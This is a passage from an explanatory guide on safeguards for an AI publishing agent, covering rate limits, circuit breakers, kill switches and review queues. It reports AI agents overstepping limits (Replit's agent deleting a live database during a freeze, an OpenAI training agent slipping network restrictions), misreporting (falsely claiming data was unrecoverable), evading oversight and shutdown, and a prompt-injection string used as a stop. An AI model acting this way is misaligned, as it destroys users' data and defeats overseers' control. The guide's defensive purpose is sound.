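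A cap on total posts works however long it takes to detect a fault. In August 2008, an editor complained in *Archive 23* of Wikipedia's bot policy talk page that a faulty bot had made nearly 1,000 edits in two hours before the editor noticed it. The editor suggested limiting new bots to five edits a minute for their first 1,000 edits. At that speed, the bot could still have made 600 edits in two hours. Another editor replied that trials were typically limited to 50 or 100 edits, which avoided the question of speed.

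### Wikipedia's rules for bots

The faulty bot made about eight edits a minute, well below the maximum in Wikipedia's bot policy. The May 2024 version of the policy gives twenty edits a minute as the accepted norm for a bot without explicit approval to go faster. That is 1,200 edits an hour, and the railway's reviewer can read 40 posts in that time. Many bot edits are tiny, such as a changed category, but Wikipedia's number is still a poor model for a publisher.

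A more useful rule in the policy is that bots on trial, and approved bots on all but the most urgent tasks, should run at a rate that lets people review their edits when necessary. The right speed depends on how many people are available and how long each edit takes to check. Because the most urgent tasks are exempt, a bot that reverts vandalism may work faster than one that renames categories. The railway could likewise give cancellations their own, faster bucket and let travel tips wait.

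Speed limits apply in addition to the approval process. An operator has to describe exactly what the bot will do, and the Bot Approvals Group, made up of experienced volunteers, decides on each task separately. Before approval, a member of the group typically permits a short trial, during which the operator supervises the bot, reviews its edits and repairs any damage. Completely new tasks usually need a new request.

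Creating many pages requires approval as well. The community never defined "large-scale" creation, but nobody opposed a suggestion of "anything more than 25 or 50" pages. The policy suggests that operators create pages in small batches, or in a project area where editors review each page before moving it into public view. For a publishing agent, the equivalent is a draft folder with a confirmation gate.

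Early experience explains the caution. According to Wikipedia's page on bot-created articles, a bot called Rambot used census data to create articles on 33,000 US settlements in 2002, adding thousands a day. About 2,000 of them, or 6%, contained an error. If the errors were spread evenly, a random sample of 50 articles would have had about a 96% chance of including at least one with an error.

A trial of that size is much less reliable at catching rarer errors. On the railway blog, where 2% of posts are wrong, 36% of 50-post trials would contain no errors. A trial can reveal that an agent is badly broken, but finding no errors doesn't establish that the error rate is low.

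Wikipedia's limits are also safer because the site keeps old versions of its pages, which editors can restore. A railway that emails its posts to subscribers can't recall them and should set lower limits. Most Wikipedia bots repeat one simple operation, and the policy generally bars unsupervised bots from making changes that depend on context, including spelling corrections. Almost everything a publishing agent writes depends on context. Since March 2026, the English Wikipedia has prohibited using language models to generate or rewrite articles, except to copyedit one's own text or translate from other Wikipedias.

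Approval for one task does not carry over well to another. A railway whose agent has written reliable timetable notices for a year has learned little about how the agent would handle questions on refunds. The railway could limit the agent to a total of 50 posts on the new task, have an editor read all of them, and raise the limit afterwards. A new model or a rewritten prompt would be a good reason to do the same.

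## Circuit breakers: stopping automatically on bad signals

A rate limit treats good and bad posts alike. A circuit breaker reacts to bad signals, such as failed calls or defective posts.

### The three states

The circuit breaker pattern comes from ordinary web software, where one program often depends on another that can be slow or offline. A program that keeps calling an unresponsive service ties up its own memory and connections while it waits, and may then fail as well. Michael Nygard described these cascading failures in *Release It!*, which was new in May 2007 (Toolshed Technologies, 2007). In *Circuit Breaker*, Fowler (2014) credits the book with popularising the pattern as a defence against them.

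The breaker is a piece of code between the program and the service. The names of its states come from electrical wiring, where a closed circuit carries current and an open one doesn't. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern*, a guide for developers, describes the cycle:

1. While the breaker is closed, calls pass through and the breaker counts recent failures. The count restarts at regular intervals, so that occasional failures don't add up.
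2. If the failures in one interval exceed a threshold, the breaker opens. It rejects every call immediately and starts a timer.
3. When the timer runs out, the breaker becomes half-open and lets a few trial calls through. If enough of them succeed in a row, it closes. A single failure opens it again.

A publishing agent can use the same states:

| State | What the agent can do | What the editor does |
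|---|---|---|
| Closed | Publish through the site's normal checks | Reads the posts that those checks send to a person |
| Open | Research and save drafts, but not reach readers | Looks for the cause |
| Half-open | Publish a few trial posts | Reads each one before it goes out |

While it is open, the breaker also has to hold posts already in the scheduler. Some network breakers record the calls they reject and repeat them once the service has recovered, which is risky for a publisher. After three hours, the railway's queue could contain 90 posts, some about delays that are over and some written before anyone fixed the fault. An editor should check or discard them.

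### Signals and their delay

The delays in this table are rough estimates:

| Signal | Typical delay | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Failed calls | Seconds | A broken tool or an expired password |
| Repeated denials | Seconds | An agent that keeps trying something forbidden |
| Duplicate text | Seconds | A loop, or a retry that published twice |
| Spike in volume or spending | Minutes | A loop or a faulty scheduler |
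| Corrections | Hours to days | Wrong facts that someone has noticed |
| Complaints | Hours to days | Errors and unwanted email |
| Platform warnings | Days | Problems big enough for the host or mail service to act |

The fast signals are a poor guide to whether a post is true. If the railway's agent writes 23:10 instead of 23:40, the call succeeds, the text is new and the volume is normal. The breaker stays closed until a passenger complains and somebody records the complaint as a defect. A breaker can't respond to a factual error that nobody has recorded, so someone has to check at least a sample of the posts.

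Platform warnings can arrive too late to help much. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, may pause a customer's use of its email service if 0.5% of emails draw complaints or 10% can't be delivered. In many cases it places the account under review first, but in others it pauses the account directly, according to AWS's *Amazon SES Sending review process FAQs*. A publisher should therefore set its own breaker lower. For a newsletter with 10,000 subscribers, 0.5% is 50 complaints, so the breaker should stop sending at perhaps 20.

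If the software that records corrections crashes, the count stays at zero and the breaker never opens. It is safer for the breaker to open when its data stop arriving.

### Knight Capital's missing stop

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, received several warnings on 1 August 2012, but none was connected to an automatic stop. About 45 minutes of faulty trading cost it more than $460 million, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

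In the preceding days, a technician had installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent orders to the market, but missed the eighth. That server still contained an old trading function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that turned on the old function, so customers' orders with that setting started it on the eighth server. The function should have stopped once it had filled each order, but Knight had moved the counter that tracked this in 2005 and never retested the function. From 212 customer orders, the system produced over four million trades, or about 1,500 a second.

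Before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the fault. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. At the opening, senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The monitoring tool displayed positions but didn't show the limits, raise alerts or block orders. Staff tried to repair the system while it was still trading, and removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers then started running the old function too.

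Knight did have an automatic shutdown elsewhere, for certain strategies of one trading group. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under its market access rule, which requires brokers to control such risks.

The order also criticises Knight for lacking a control that compared the orders leaving the system with those entering it. A publisher can use the same kind of control, because it doesn't require anyone to judge the content. The harness counts approved and published posts, and the breaker opens if more posts have gone out than an editor approved. This would catch a loop at the first extra post, but it wouldn't catch an approved post with a wrong departure time.

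### The denial rule in auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode has a simple circuit breaker. If the classifier denies three actions in a row or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic describes the rule as a backstop against an agent that repeatedly pushes towards a result the user wouldn't want.

The count of consecutive denials catches an agent stuck on one forbidden action. An agent that mixes forbidden actions with permitted ones may never reach three denials in a row, but each denial still adds to the session total. False alarms should rarely trip the breaker. At the 0.4% false positive rate that Anthropic measured, 20 false denials would take about 5,000 calls on average, though they could come faster if the agent kept repeating the same harmless call.

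Codex has a similar rule for sessions in which a second agent reviews its requests. This "rejection circuit breaker", as OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls it, aborts the current turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. Old denials drop out of the window, so a turn doesn't trip the breaker just because it is long. If the reviewer denies a tenth of requests, Claude Code's total reaches 20 after about 200 reviewed actions, while the Codex window contains about five denials, half its limit.

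Neither company stops the agent at the first denial, which makes sense because in OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable solution after a denial in more than half of cases. OpenAI stops the agent after repeated denials, partly to make it less likely to game the reviewer. For publishing, three attempts is a lenient limit, because a bad post may get through on the second or third wording.

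In a March 2026 engineering post, Anthropic said that auto mode ends the process when no person is present. By late November, its documentation described a weaker rule for unattended runs that can't ask for approval, under which the denied action doesn't run but Claude keeps working. A scheduled publishing agent under this rule could keep trying all night. An operator who wants the run to end has to count the denials in separate code.

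When a user is present, auto mode resumes once they approve the next prompt. Users approve almost every prompt, so it probably resumes quickly in most cases, whether or not anyone has looked into why it stopped.

### Choosing a threshold

Denials are easy to count because the software produces them. To count defects, somebody has to check posts and record the results. Suppose the railway's breaker opens at three or more defects in 20 checked posts. If each post has the same probability p of a defect and errors are independent, the chance that a window of 20 posts trips the breaker is:

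P(trip) = 1 − (1 − p)²⁰ − 20p(1 − p)¹⁹ − 190p²(1 − p)¹⁸

The three subtracted terms are the chances of zero, one and two defects. At the railway's usual defect rate of 2%, they are 66.8%, 27.2% and 5.3%, which leaves 0.7%. The same calculation for other defect rates and thresholds gives:

| Defect rate | Trips at two or more | Trips at three or more | Trips at four or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 0.06% |
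| 5% | 26% | 7.5% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 61% | 32% | 13% |
| 20% | 93% | 79% | 59% |

A threshold of two would stop the agent on about half of all ordinary days, because a day's 240 posts make up 12 windows. A threshold of four would miss 41% of windows in which a fifth of the posts are wrong. Three is a reasonable compromise for a sudden, serious fault, but it is slow to detect a rise in the error rate from 2% to 5%.

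With a threshold of three and 12 separate windows, about 8% of ordinary days would include a false trip. In practice, a breaker would usually check the last 20 posts after every new one. These windows overlap, so three defects spread across posts 15 to 25 count together, whereas separate windows would split them after post 20. Overlap raises the chance of a false trip to roughly 18% a day, or nearly one per five-day week, but it also detects real faults sooner.

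The formula assumes that errors are independent, but a misread timetable produces a cluster of errors, and the breaker opens at the third. Such clusters can trip the breaker more often than the formula predicts, even if the average error rate stays at 2%, but these trips are justified.

The formula also assumes that the checker is always right. If the checker finds only 71% of defects, as the best system in Litvak's test did, the chance that the breaker trips at a true defect rate of 20% falls from 79% to about 56%. If the same checker flags 10% of good posts, 39% of ordinary windows trip the breaker. A person should therefore confirm each flagged defect before the breaker counts it.

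At 30 posts an hour, the railway needs 40 minutes to collect 20 checked posts if someone checks every post. If someone checks only one in four, it needs two hours and 40 minutes, and 80 posts go through the system in that time. At a defect rate of 20%, up to 16 of them are wrong.

The breaker shouldn't have to wait for a full window before opening on a serious defect. Fowler suggests different thresholds for different errors, such as ten for time-outs and three for failed connections. Similarly, the railway's breaker could allow three misspelled station names but open at the first wrong time for a last train.

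### What to stop and who may restart it

A breaker can cover one tool, one channel such as the newsletter, one agent, or all agents. A breaker that covers too much can miss a local fault. Suppose a tenth of the railway's posts concern refunds, and 20% of these are wrong, compared with 2% of the other posts. The overall defect rate is then 3.8%, and a breaker covering all posts trips in only about 4% of windows. A separate breaker for refunds would trip in 79% of its windows. But at three refund posts an hour, it would take almost seven hours to fill a 20-post window, so the refund breaker should use a smaller one.

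Microsoft similarly warns that using one breaker for several independent services may block the healthy ones too. But agents that use the same timetable data or the same prompt can all fail for the same reason, so a fault in one is grounds for stopping them all. A platform may also stop more than the publisher would choose to. AWS, for example, pauses a whole sending account, so a railway that uses one account for newsletters and ticket confirmations could lose both.

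Automatic reset suits network faults because they often clear up by themselves, and a trial call immediately shows whether an overloaded server has recovered. But waiting doesn't correct an outdated timetable, and the software counts a trial post as a success as soon as the website accepts it, even if the departure time is wrong. When bad content trips the breaker, a person should find and fix the cause before switching the breaker to half-open.

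The number of trial posts matters too. If 20% of posts are still wrong, five trial posts have a 33% chance of containing no errors, while 20 have about a 1% chance. But if a single error reopens the breaker, an agent that has returned to its usual 2% error rate would also fail the 20-post test about a third of the time. The trial posts should be of the kind that went wrong, because accurate travel tips don't show that the agent now reads timetables correctly.

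Fowler recommends that operations staff be able to trip or reset a breaker by hand, and that the software log every change of state. On the railway blog, any editor could open the breaker, but only someone who knows why it opened should close it. The agent must not have access to the setting. If AWS pauses an account, the publisher can't lift the pause and has to ask for a review, according to AWS's *Reputation metrics messages*.

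A breaker that opens at two in the morning may stay open until someone arrives at work, and passengers still need to know about cancelled trains. Microsoft suggests that an open breaker can return a default answer instead of an error. While the agent is stopped, the railway could similarly use a simple program, without a language model, to publish cancellations from its database in a fixed format.

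## Kill switches and autopublish switches

A circuit breaker would probably not trip if the railway's agent published a joke about slow trains an hour after an accident, so an editor who sees the joke needs a way to stop the agent by hand.

### Five ways to stop an agent

An editor who wants to "stop the agent" could do any of five things:

| Stop | What it does | What can still reach readers |
|---|---|---|
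| Stop generating | The agent writes no new posts | Finished posts that are waiting to go out |
| Stop publishing | The publishing service sends nothing | Posts that take another route |
| Empty the queue | Scheduled posts become drafts again | New posts, if the agent is still running |
| End running processes | The agent's program shuts down | Posts in a separate scheduler, and posts from a new run if something restarts the program |
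| Revoke credentials | The agent's passwords and keys stop working | Posts that another service sends with its own password |

In an emergency, the railway should first stop publishing. This protects readers directly, and the agent does little harm if it keeps writing drafts. If the stop also covers scheduled posts, someone can review the queue later. Ending processes and revoking credentials help when the agent may have found another way to reach readers. But ending a process can destroy the record of what the agent was doing, unless the harness has already saved it.

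Products often offer some of these stops as separate settings with similar names. Girton's *Turn automatic content publishing on or off* explains the settings of Blaze, which by default generates posts and publishes them on all of a customer's connected platforms. If the customer turns off Auto Content Generation, Blaze creates no new posts, but existing posts with the status "Autoscheduled" still go live. Someone who turns off generation after finding a bad post may see more posts appear, perhaps with the same mistake. If the customer turns off Auto Publishing instead, Blaze keeps creating posts every week and leaves the customer to review and schedule them. A master setting, Autopilot, disables both.

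Auto Publishing is an autopublish switch, a type of control that works better for routine use than for emergencies because it may apply only to new posts. Some software reads the setting when a post is finished and stores the result with the post, for example as "scheduled for Friday". Turning the switch off on Thursday then won't stop that post. An operator can test for this by scheduling a harmless post ten minutes ahead, turning the switch off and waiting to see whether it publishes.

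### One flag, read before every send

A simple kill switch for publishing is a flag, a single stored value that the publishing service reads immediately before it sends anything. Nylas, a company whose software connects programs to mailboxes, recommends this order for an agent that sends email without human review:

1. The service checks the kill switch and blocks the email if someone has turned it on.
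2. It compares the recipient with the list of permitted addresses.
3. It checks the rate cap.
4. It sends the email.
5. It logs the result. It also logs every email it blocked and the check that blocked it.

The kill switch comes first because it has to override everything else. The recipient check comes before the rate cap so a forbidden address doesn't count toward the cap. During a stop, the agent can still read incoming mail, which helps the people looking for the fault.

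Nylas' sample code keeps the count of sent emails in memory, so an operator who restarts the process during an incident also resets the rate cap. The railway should store the count next to the flag instead.

The flag check belongs in the publishing service because the agent's harness doesn't handle every post. *Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides on controlling agents, points out that the harness's permission rules don't apply when an ordinary program calls an outside service directly. A scheduler that releases posts at a set time is such a program.

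In some tests, AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. The agent's account should therefore have no write access to the flag or to the code that reads it.

The service also needs a rule for when it can't read the flag. Nylas suggests storing the flag in a database, in a settings service, or as a file the operator can create. The file is the riskiest choice if its presence means "stop", because if the disk fails, the service finds no file and continues to publish. Storing an explicit permission to publish is safer, because a missing or unreadable value then blocks the post. The drawback of failing closed is that a database fault also blocks posts that are fine.

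The flag should stop the agent's posts but not the editors', because editors may need to publish a correction while the agent is stopped. The simple program that announces cancellations in a fixed format needs its own flag for the same reason.

### What gets past the flag

When the editor turns the switch on, some posts have already passed the check but haven't reached readers. Suppose the railway sends its newsletter to 10,000 subscribers. If the publishing service sends the whole list to a mail service in one request, it reads the flag only once, and turning the switch on a minute later doesn't stop any of the emails. If it sends the list in batches of 500 and reads the flag before each one, at most one more batch goes out after the editor turns the switch on.

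Slow checks create a similar gap. If a model takes half a minute to compare a post with its sources, someone may turn the switch on during that time. UT Austin's slides recommend rechecking conditions right before an action. The service can do this with the flag by reading it once at the start, to avoid useless work, and again just before sending the post.

Large sites often run several servers, and each may cache the flag, keeping a local copy that it refreshes periodically. If the copy refreshes every minute, a server can keep publishing for up to a minute after the stop. At 30 posts an hour, that is usually one post at most, but a mail server that sends 100 emails a second can send 6,000. The mail server should read the original flag before each batch of emails. If a server can't refresh its copy, it should block posts once the copy is a minute old, because otherwise the stop may never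 reach it.

Scheduled jobs can undo a stop. If a job starts the railway's agent every ten minutes, an editor who ends the agent's process at 14:02 will find a new one running at 14:10. Other jobs release finished posts, and the flag stops these posts only if the railway's own publishing service releases them. If the agent has already sent next week's posts to a social media platform's scheduler, the platform will publish them without checking the flag. The railway can avoid this by keeping scheduled posts on its own system until they are due.

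Copies of the site's password can be hard to find, because they may be on the agent's server, on a test server and in a script on an engineer's laptop. Deleting one copy leaves the others working, so the operator has to cancel the password at the website itself. Some services also issue temporary access tokens that remain valid until they expire, even after the password is cancelled, and the operator may have to end open sessions separately. An agent with its own account is easier to stop, because if it uses an editor's account, cancelling the password also locks the editor out.

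### Stop drills

The railway can find out whether all this works by practising a stop and measuring the time from the decision to the last post:

1. Set up a test website and mailing list that only staff can see, with the same software as the real ones.
2. Let the agent publish harmless posts there by every route, including the scheduler and the newsletter.
3. At a random time, tell the person on duty to stop the agent, and write down the time.
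4. Record when that person turns the switch on.
5. Watch the test site and inboxes for further posts, and note when the last one arrives.
6. Look through the scheduler for posts that would still go out tomorrow or next week.

Suppose the order to stop the agent comes at 14:00. The editor needs six minutes to find the right login and turns on the kill switch at 14:06. One server uses an old copy of the flag until 14:07, and the last emails from an open batch arrive at 14:08. The stop takes eight minutes, long enough for the agent to publish four posts at its usual speed.

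Nylas claims that its switch can stop sending in under ten seconds. That may be true of the software, but in this example the editor caused most of the delay, so a link to the switch on every editor's phone would save more time than a shorter refresh interval. The railway also learns little from weekday afternoon drills about the delay on a Sunday night, when the only person with access may be asleep.

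The measured time is only the last part of T in the exposure bound. If a passenger reports a wrong post after two hours, cutting the stop time from eight minutes to one reduces T by only about 5%. A faster stop matters much more for a newsletter, which can reach every subscriber within minutes.

People running a drill should check the test site, not the agent, for the time of the last post. UT Austin's slides advise recording each effect and verifying it against the outside world, because an agent's report isn't evidence that something happened.

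### The Replit deletion

A freeze is a period in which nobody may change a system, and the easiest way to tell an agent about one is in the prompt. In July 2025, during such a freeze, a coding agent deleted the live database of SaaStr, which runs a community for founders of software businesses. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, was building an app with the agent on Replit, a service that lets people create software by describing it.

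According to SaaStr, the agent kept changing code during freezes despite repeated instructions not to, including eleven warnings in capital letters. On the ninth day, after some database queries returned nothing, it ran destructive commands that deleted 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. It then falsely told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data. SaaStr later recovered the database.

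The account comes from an angry customer, and Fortune (2025) based its report on Lemkin's social media posts, so the report doesn't independently confirm it. But within 72 hours Replit's chief executive announced changes that fit the account. The technical cause is also fairly clear. Development and live data shared one database, and the agent had working access to it. The freeze was only an instruction and didn't remove that access (UT Austin slides).

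Summer Yue's instruction to OpenClaw had dropped out of the agent's context, but Lemkin kept repeating his, and the agent still ran the commands.

Replit's main remedy was to separate the development and production databases and restrict the agent to the development one by default. According to Replit's current documentation, the production database opens in read-only mode in its database tool. The company also announced a planning mode, in which users can discuss changes without the agent making any. SaaStr welcomed this but doubted that it would enforce a freeze.

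If the railway wants no posts from its agent during two days of strike negotiations, an editor should turn on the kill switch or move the agent to an account that can't publish. An instruction in the prompt is still worth adding, since it may stop the agent from wasting its step budget on attempts to publish.

### How outsiders stop bots on Wikipedia

The people who notice a bad post often don't work for the publisher. A passenger who finds a wrong departure time on the railway blog can only complain and wait. Wikipedia gives outsiders more power over its bots.

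Some Wikipedia bots read a control page before they edit, so another editor can disable the bot by changing one word on that page. Wikipedia's bot policy suggests this but doesn't require it. Many bots also have a stop button on their user page, which editors who notice a serious malfunction should try before talking to the operator. The operator remains responsible for the bot's edits even when others can control it.

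An open control page also lets a vandal turn off a useful bot. Wikipedia's editors can restrict who may change the page, but then fewer people can stop the bot in an emergency. A publisher can ease this conflict by making the agent easier to stop than to restart. The railway could let all station staff stop its agent but let only editors restart it, because a mistaken stop would only delay a few posts.

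A control page works only if the bot's own code reads it. If the operator has made a mistake in that code, the bot will keep editing. Editors can then ask an administrator for a block, which Wikipedia's software enforces regardless of what the bot does. Administrators can also block a bot that runs without approval or departs from its approved task. A block applies to an account, though, so a bot whose login has expired might keep editing as an anonymous visitor. The policy therefore requires new bots to include a check that stops them from editing while logged out.

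### TomWikiAssist

In March 2026, volunteers on the English Wikipedia had to stop an agent whose operator had not sought approval. The account, TomWikiAssist, ran on Claude and OpenClaw and created articles on subjects such as AI safety. According to *The Interrogation* (2026), a post on the agent's blog, the operator set a general direction, the agent chose the articles, and the operator didn't review the edits before they went live. Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026) reports that the agent later said it had skipped the approval process because it was slow.

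On 6 March, volunteers who check new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated. When they asked, the agent confirmed that it was an AI, and an administrator blocked the account. The block stopped it from editing articles, but blocked accounts can normally still post on their own talk page, where other editors leave messages. The agent used that page to answer questions and to accuse an editor of misconduct. Administrators then removed its access to the talk page.

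An editor had also tried to stop the model itself. The editor posted a string of characters on the talk page that should trigger safety features in systems that run on Claude. Sources disagree on whether it worked:

- The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, an article on a blog about Wikipedia, reports that the agent fell silent after the first attempt, before the block. A second attempt several days later had no effect. An editor who searched the project's public code found evidence that the operator had changed it in between.
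- Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026) reports that the string didn't work, without mentioning an earlier success. The agent's blog also claims that the string doesn't affect its responses.

The Wikipedian's version is more detailed, and a change to the code would explain why the second attempt failed. But the agent's silence doesn't prove that the string stopped it, because the agent may not have been running. The denial on the blog is also weak evidence, because the agent might have had no record of a session that the string cut short.

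Either way, this is a poor kill switch because the string is itself a prompt injection. The better an operator protects an agent against injections, the less likely the string is to stop it. If the string does work, anyone can use it, including someone who wants to silence a railway's customer service.

After losing access to Wikipedia, the agent published its complaint on its blog and on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Malwarebytes reports that the Moltbook post included ways to get around the string. According to Gizmodo, the operator later said that he "might have suggested" writing about the experience, so the posts are not good evidence that the agent decided on its own to continue elsewhere. They do show that Wikipedia's administrators could block the agent from Wikipedia but not from publishing on other sites. Only the operator, or a company that supplied the model or the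 computer, could have stopped it everywhere.

Editors must also recognise an agent's account before they can block it. On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which ignored warnings and connected through home internet addresses. The Wikipedian reports that it went quiet and was blocked. TomWikiAssist, by contrast, had disclosed what it was when asked.

### Kill switches for sale

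During 2026, several companies began to sell kill switches to businesses that run many agents. They describe their products roughly like this:

| Product | What an operator can stop |
|---|---|
| JetStream's AI Kill Switch | One agent, by revoking its access rights |
| Straiker's Agentic Kill Switch | One agent, or its access to particular tools and data |
| MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch | A request, a session, an agent or a whole company account |
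| CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch | One agent, its restart on the same computers and its network access |

JetStream's main selling point is that a company can stop one agent while the others keep working, and can reverse the stop later, according to Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents* (2026). Straiker promises in *As AI Agents Go Rogue* (2026) to take an agent offline "in seconds". Salesforce's MuleSoft blocks the credentials an agent needs and claims that the stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. These are all the sellers' own claims, and there seem to be no independent tests so far.

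The security company CrowdStrike followed with its own switch on 3 November, according to The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents*. The switch initially stops agents only at a gateway, but will "soon" be able to stop them on the computer itself, according to TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents*. A buyer should therefore ask what happens to an agent whose actions don't pass through the gateway.

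These products mainly end processes and revoke access, which probably wouldn't stop posts already in an outside scheduler. A publisher that buys such a product still needs its own flag in the publishing service and a way to empty the queue.

Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, raises a different objection in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*. He says of the kill switch that "a brake doesn't tell you when to press it", and he thinks the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop. Axios gives some evidence for this from Anthropic, whose automated monitoring had ten chances to catch each of 40 simulated attacks designed to be hard to detect. It never caught half of them, and it caught only eight every time. Ordinary faults may be easier to spot, though a wrong departure time may not be. Some products can also trigger the switch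 automatically, but someone still has to choose which signal should trigger it.

### The cost of a broad stop

OpenAI's experience in September 2026 involved model training rather than publishing, but it shows how a stop can fail and how disruptive a broad one can be. On 20 September, an agent in a training run had to identify the author of a blog post without access to the live internet. Its searches failed, and it found a gap in the network restrictions that let it exchange messages with an outside chatbot. After a successful test, it sent the chatbot 18 questions, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

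The monitoring raised an alert, but the run didn't stop automatically as it should have, which left staff unsure whether to stop it. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. The agent on the railway blog could publish 75 posts in that time.

In August, OpenAI described a rule meant to prevent such delays. Staff should pause the affected activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. The September stop took five times as long. A drill could have revealed that the automatic stop didn't work and that people didn't know what to do when it failed.

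OpenAI first stopped only the affected run. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The pause was to last until the company had confirmed that the gap was closed and had done further testing. The wider stop made sense because other runs might have had the same gap, but it also halted work where nothing had gone wrong. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* notes that this was the company's second pause in three months.

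The earlier pause gives a better idea of the cost. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks after its agents had compromised the AI platform Hugging Face, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Staff assessed workloads one by one before letting them resume, and moved safety research to the secured systems first. Meeting the stricter security standards caused significant costs and delays, though the company gave no total. The expanded monitoring alone added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered.

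Stopping all of a publisher's posts does little harm if the stop is short. Suppose the railway's refund posts, a tenth of the total, have all started to go wrong, and an editor needs 20 minutes to work out which posts are affected. Stopping everything for those 20 minutes delays about nine good posts and prevents about one bad one. That is probably worthwhile, since most posts can wait 20 minutes. But a stop that lasts all day holds back 216 good posts, including service notices that are useless by the evening.

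The railway can limit this drawback with one flag for the whole site and another for each type of post. The publishing service sends a post only if both flags allow it. An editor can then stop all posts, find the fault, and reopen the unaffected types while posts about refunds stay blocked. The railway has to set up these flags in advance, because an editor can't sort posts into types during an incident.

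## Review capacity and the rate of publishing

Unlike a kill switch, which delays good posts only when someone uses it, a confirmation gate delays every post it holds. The length of the delay depends largely on how close the reviewer is to full capacity.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on reviewing AI output where errors have serious consequences, gives a minimum condition for proper review. The number of outputs multiplied by the time each review takes must not exceed the reviewers' available time. On the railway blog, reviewing 240 posts at 90 seconds each takes six hours of an eight-hour day. If each post needed 4.5 minutes, as AI-drafted clinical notes did in one simulation, the same posts would take 18 hours. One reviewer could then read only 44% of them at that pace and would have to skip the rest or read faster, either of which would let more errors through.

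Meeting this condition doesn't guarantee a quick review, because drafts don't arrive exactly when the reviewer is free.

### Waiting near full capacity

In the simplest queue model, drafts arrive at random at an average rate of λ an hour. One reviewer handles them in order and can finish μ an hour on average. The mean time from a draft's arrival to the end of its review is:

mean time to clearance = 1/(μ − λ)

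With μ = 40, this gives:

| Drafts an hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average number of posts waiting or under review | Mean time to clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 1 | 3 minutes |
| 30 | 75% | 3 | 6 minutes |
| 36 | 90% | 9 | 15 minutes |
| 39 | 97.5% | 39 | 1 hour |
| 40 or more | 100% | No stable limit | No stable limit |

Going from 30 to 39 drafts an hour gives the reviewer 30% more work but makes the average post take ten times as long to get through review. A backlog clears at the rate of the reviewer's spare capacity, μ − λ, which falls from ten posts an hour to one. Suppose a long phone call leaves ten extra posts in the queue. The reviewer clears them in one hour at 30 drafts an hour but needs ten hours at 39, and there will probably be another phone call before then.

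At exactly 40 drafts an hour, the reviewer is fast enough on average but still falls behind, because time spent idle in quiet moments can't be made up later. At 45 drafts an hour, the backlog grows by about five posts an hour and reaches 40 by the end of the day.

In this model, one post in 20 takes at least three times as long as the mean. That threshold is 18 minutes at 30 drafts an hour and 45 minutes at 36.

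A publisher can also use the formula to choose a drafting rate. To keep the average at ten minutes, the reviewer needs spare capacity for six posts an hour, so the agent should write at most 34 an hour. The railway could instead add a second editor who works equally fast and shares the queue. At 39 drafts an hour, this would cut the average from an hour to about two minutes, but each editor would be idle about half the time.

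### Uneven reviews and batches

The formula assumes that drafts arrive independently, that most reviews are short but a few are long, and that the reviewer always works at the same average speed. It also describes a queue that has run for a long time. At 39 drafts an hour, a queue that starts empty every morning doesn't have time to build up fully in eight hours, so the average wait for the day would be closer to 20 minutes than to an hour.

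Drafts take longer to clear when review times vary more, even if the average review time stays the same. If every review took exactly 90 seconds, the mean time to clearance at 30 drafts an hour would fall from 6 minutes to just under 4. If 19 reviews in 20 took one minute and the other took 11, perhaps because the editor had to call the control room, the mean would rise to 8.5 minutes.

Errors that the reviewer misses can create extra work later. Suppose the editor of the railway blog catches half of the wrong posts, and each one missed later takes 20 minutes to correct. Only 1% of posts need correcting later, but if the same editor makes the corrections, the mean time to clearance rises from 6 minutes to almost 16.

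*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) shows that this effect can cancel out the benefit of faster drafting. In its example, a task takes a person one hour by hand. With an AI draft, review takes half an hour, but occasional long repairs raise the average to 51 minutes. When one task arrives every two hours, the average wait before work begins is about 42 minutes with AI and 33 without it. AI shortens the wait only when more than about three tasks arrive every four hours, when the manual queue is close to overload. The numbers are invented, but a publisher can check its own case by recording how long editors spend on each post, including later corrections.

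Batches lengthen the queue too. If drafts arrive in groups of k at random times, and everything else stays the same, the mean time to clearance becomes:

(k + 1)/2 × 1/(μ − λ)

Posts on the railway blog take 18 minutes on average instead of 6 when they arrive in groups of five, even though the agent still writes 30 an hour. If the agent writes the whole day's 240 posts overnight, the average post waits three hours after the editor arrives. Delivering one draft every two minutes reduces the average to 3.3 minutes. This spacing has no drawback for routine posts, but the railway can't use it for cancellations during a storm.

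### When review pays

Whether a review is worth its cost depends on what it prevents. Let p be the chance that a post contains an error, c the chance that the reviewer catches it, L the loss avoided by catching it, and r the cost of the review, including the delay. Review pays if:

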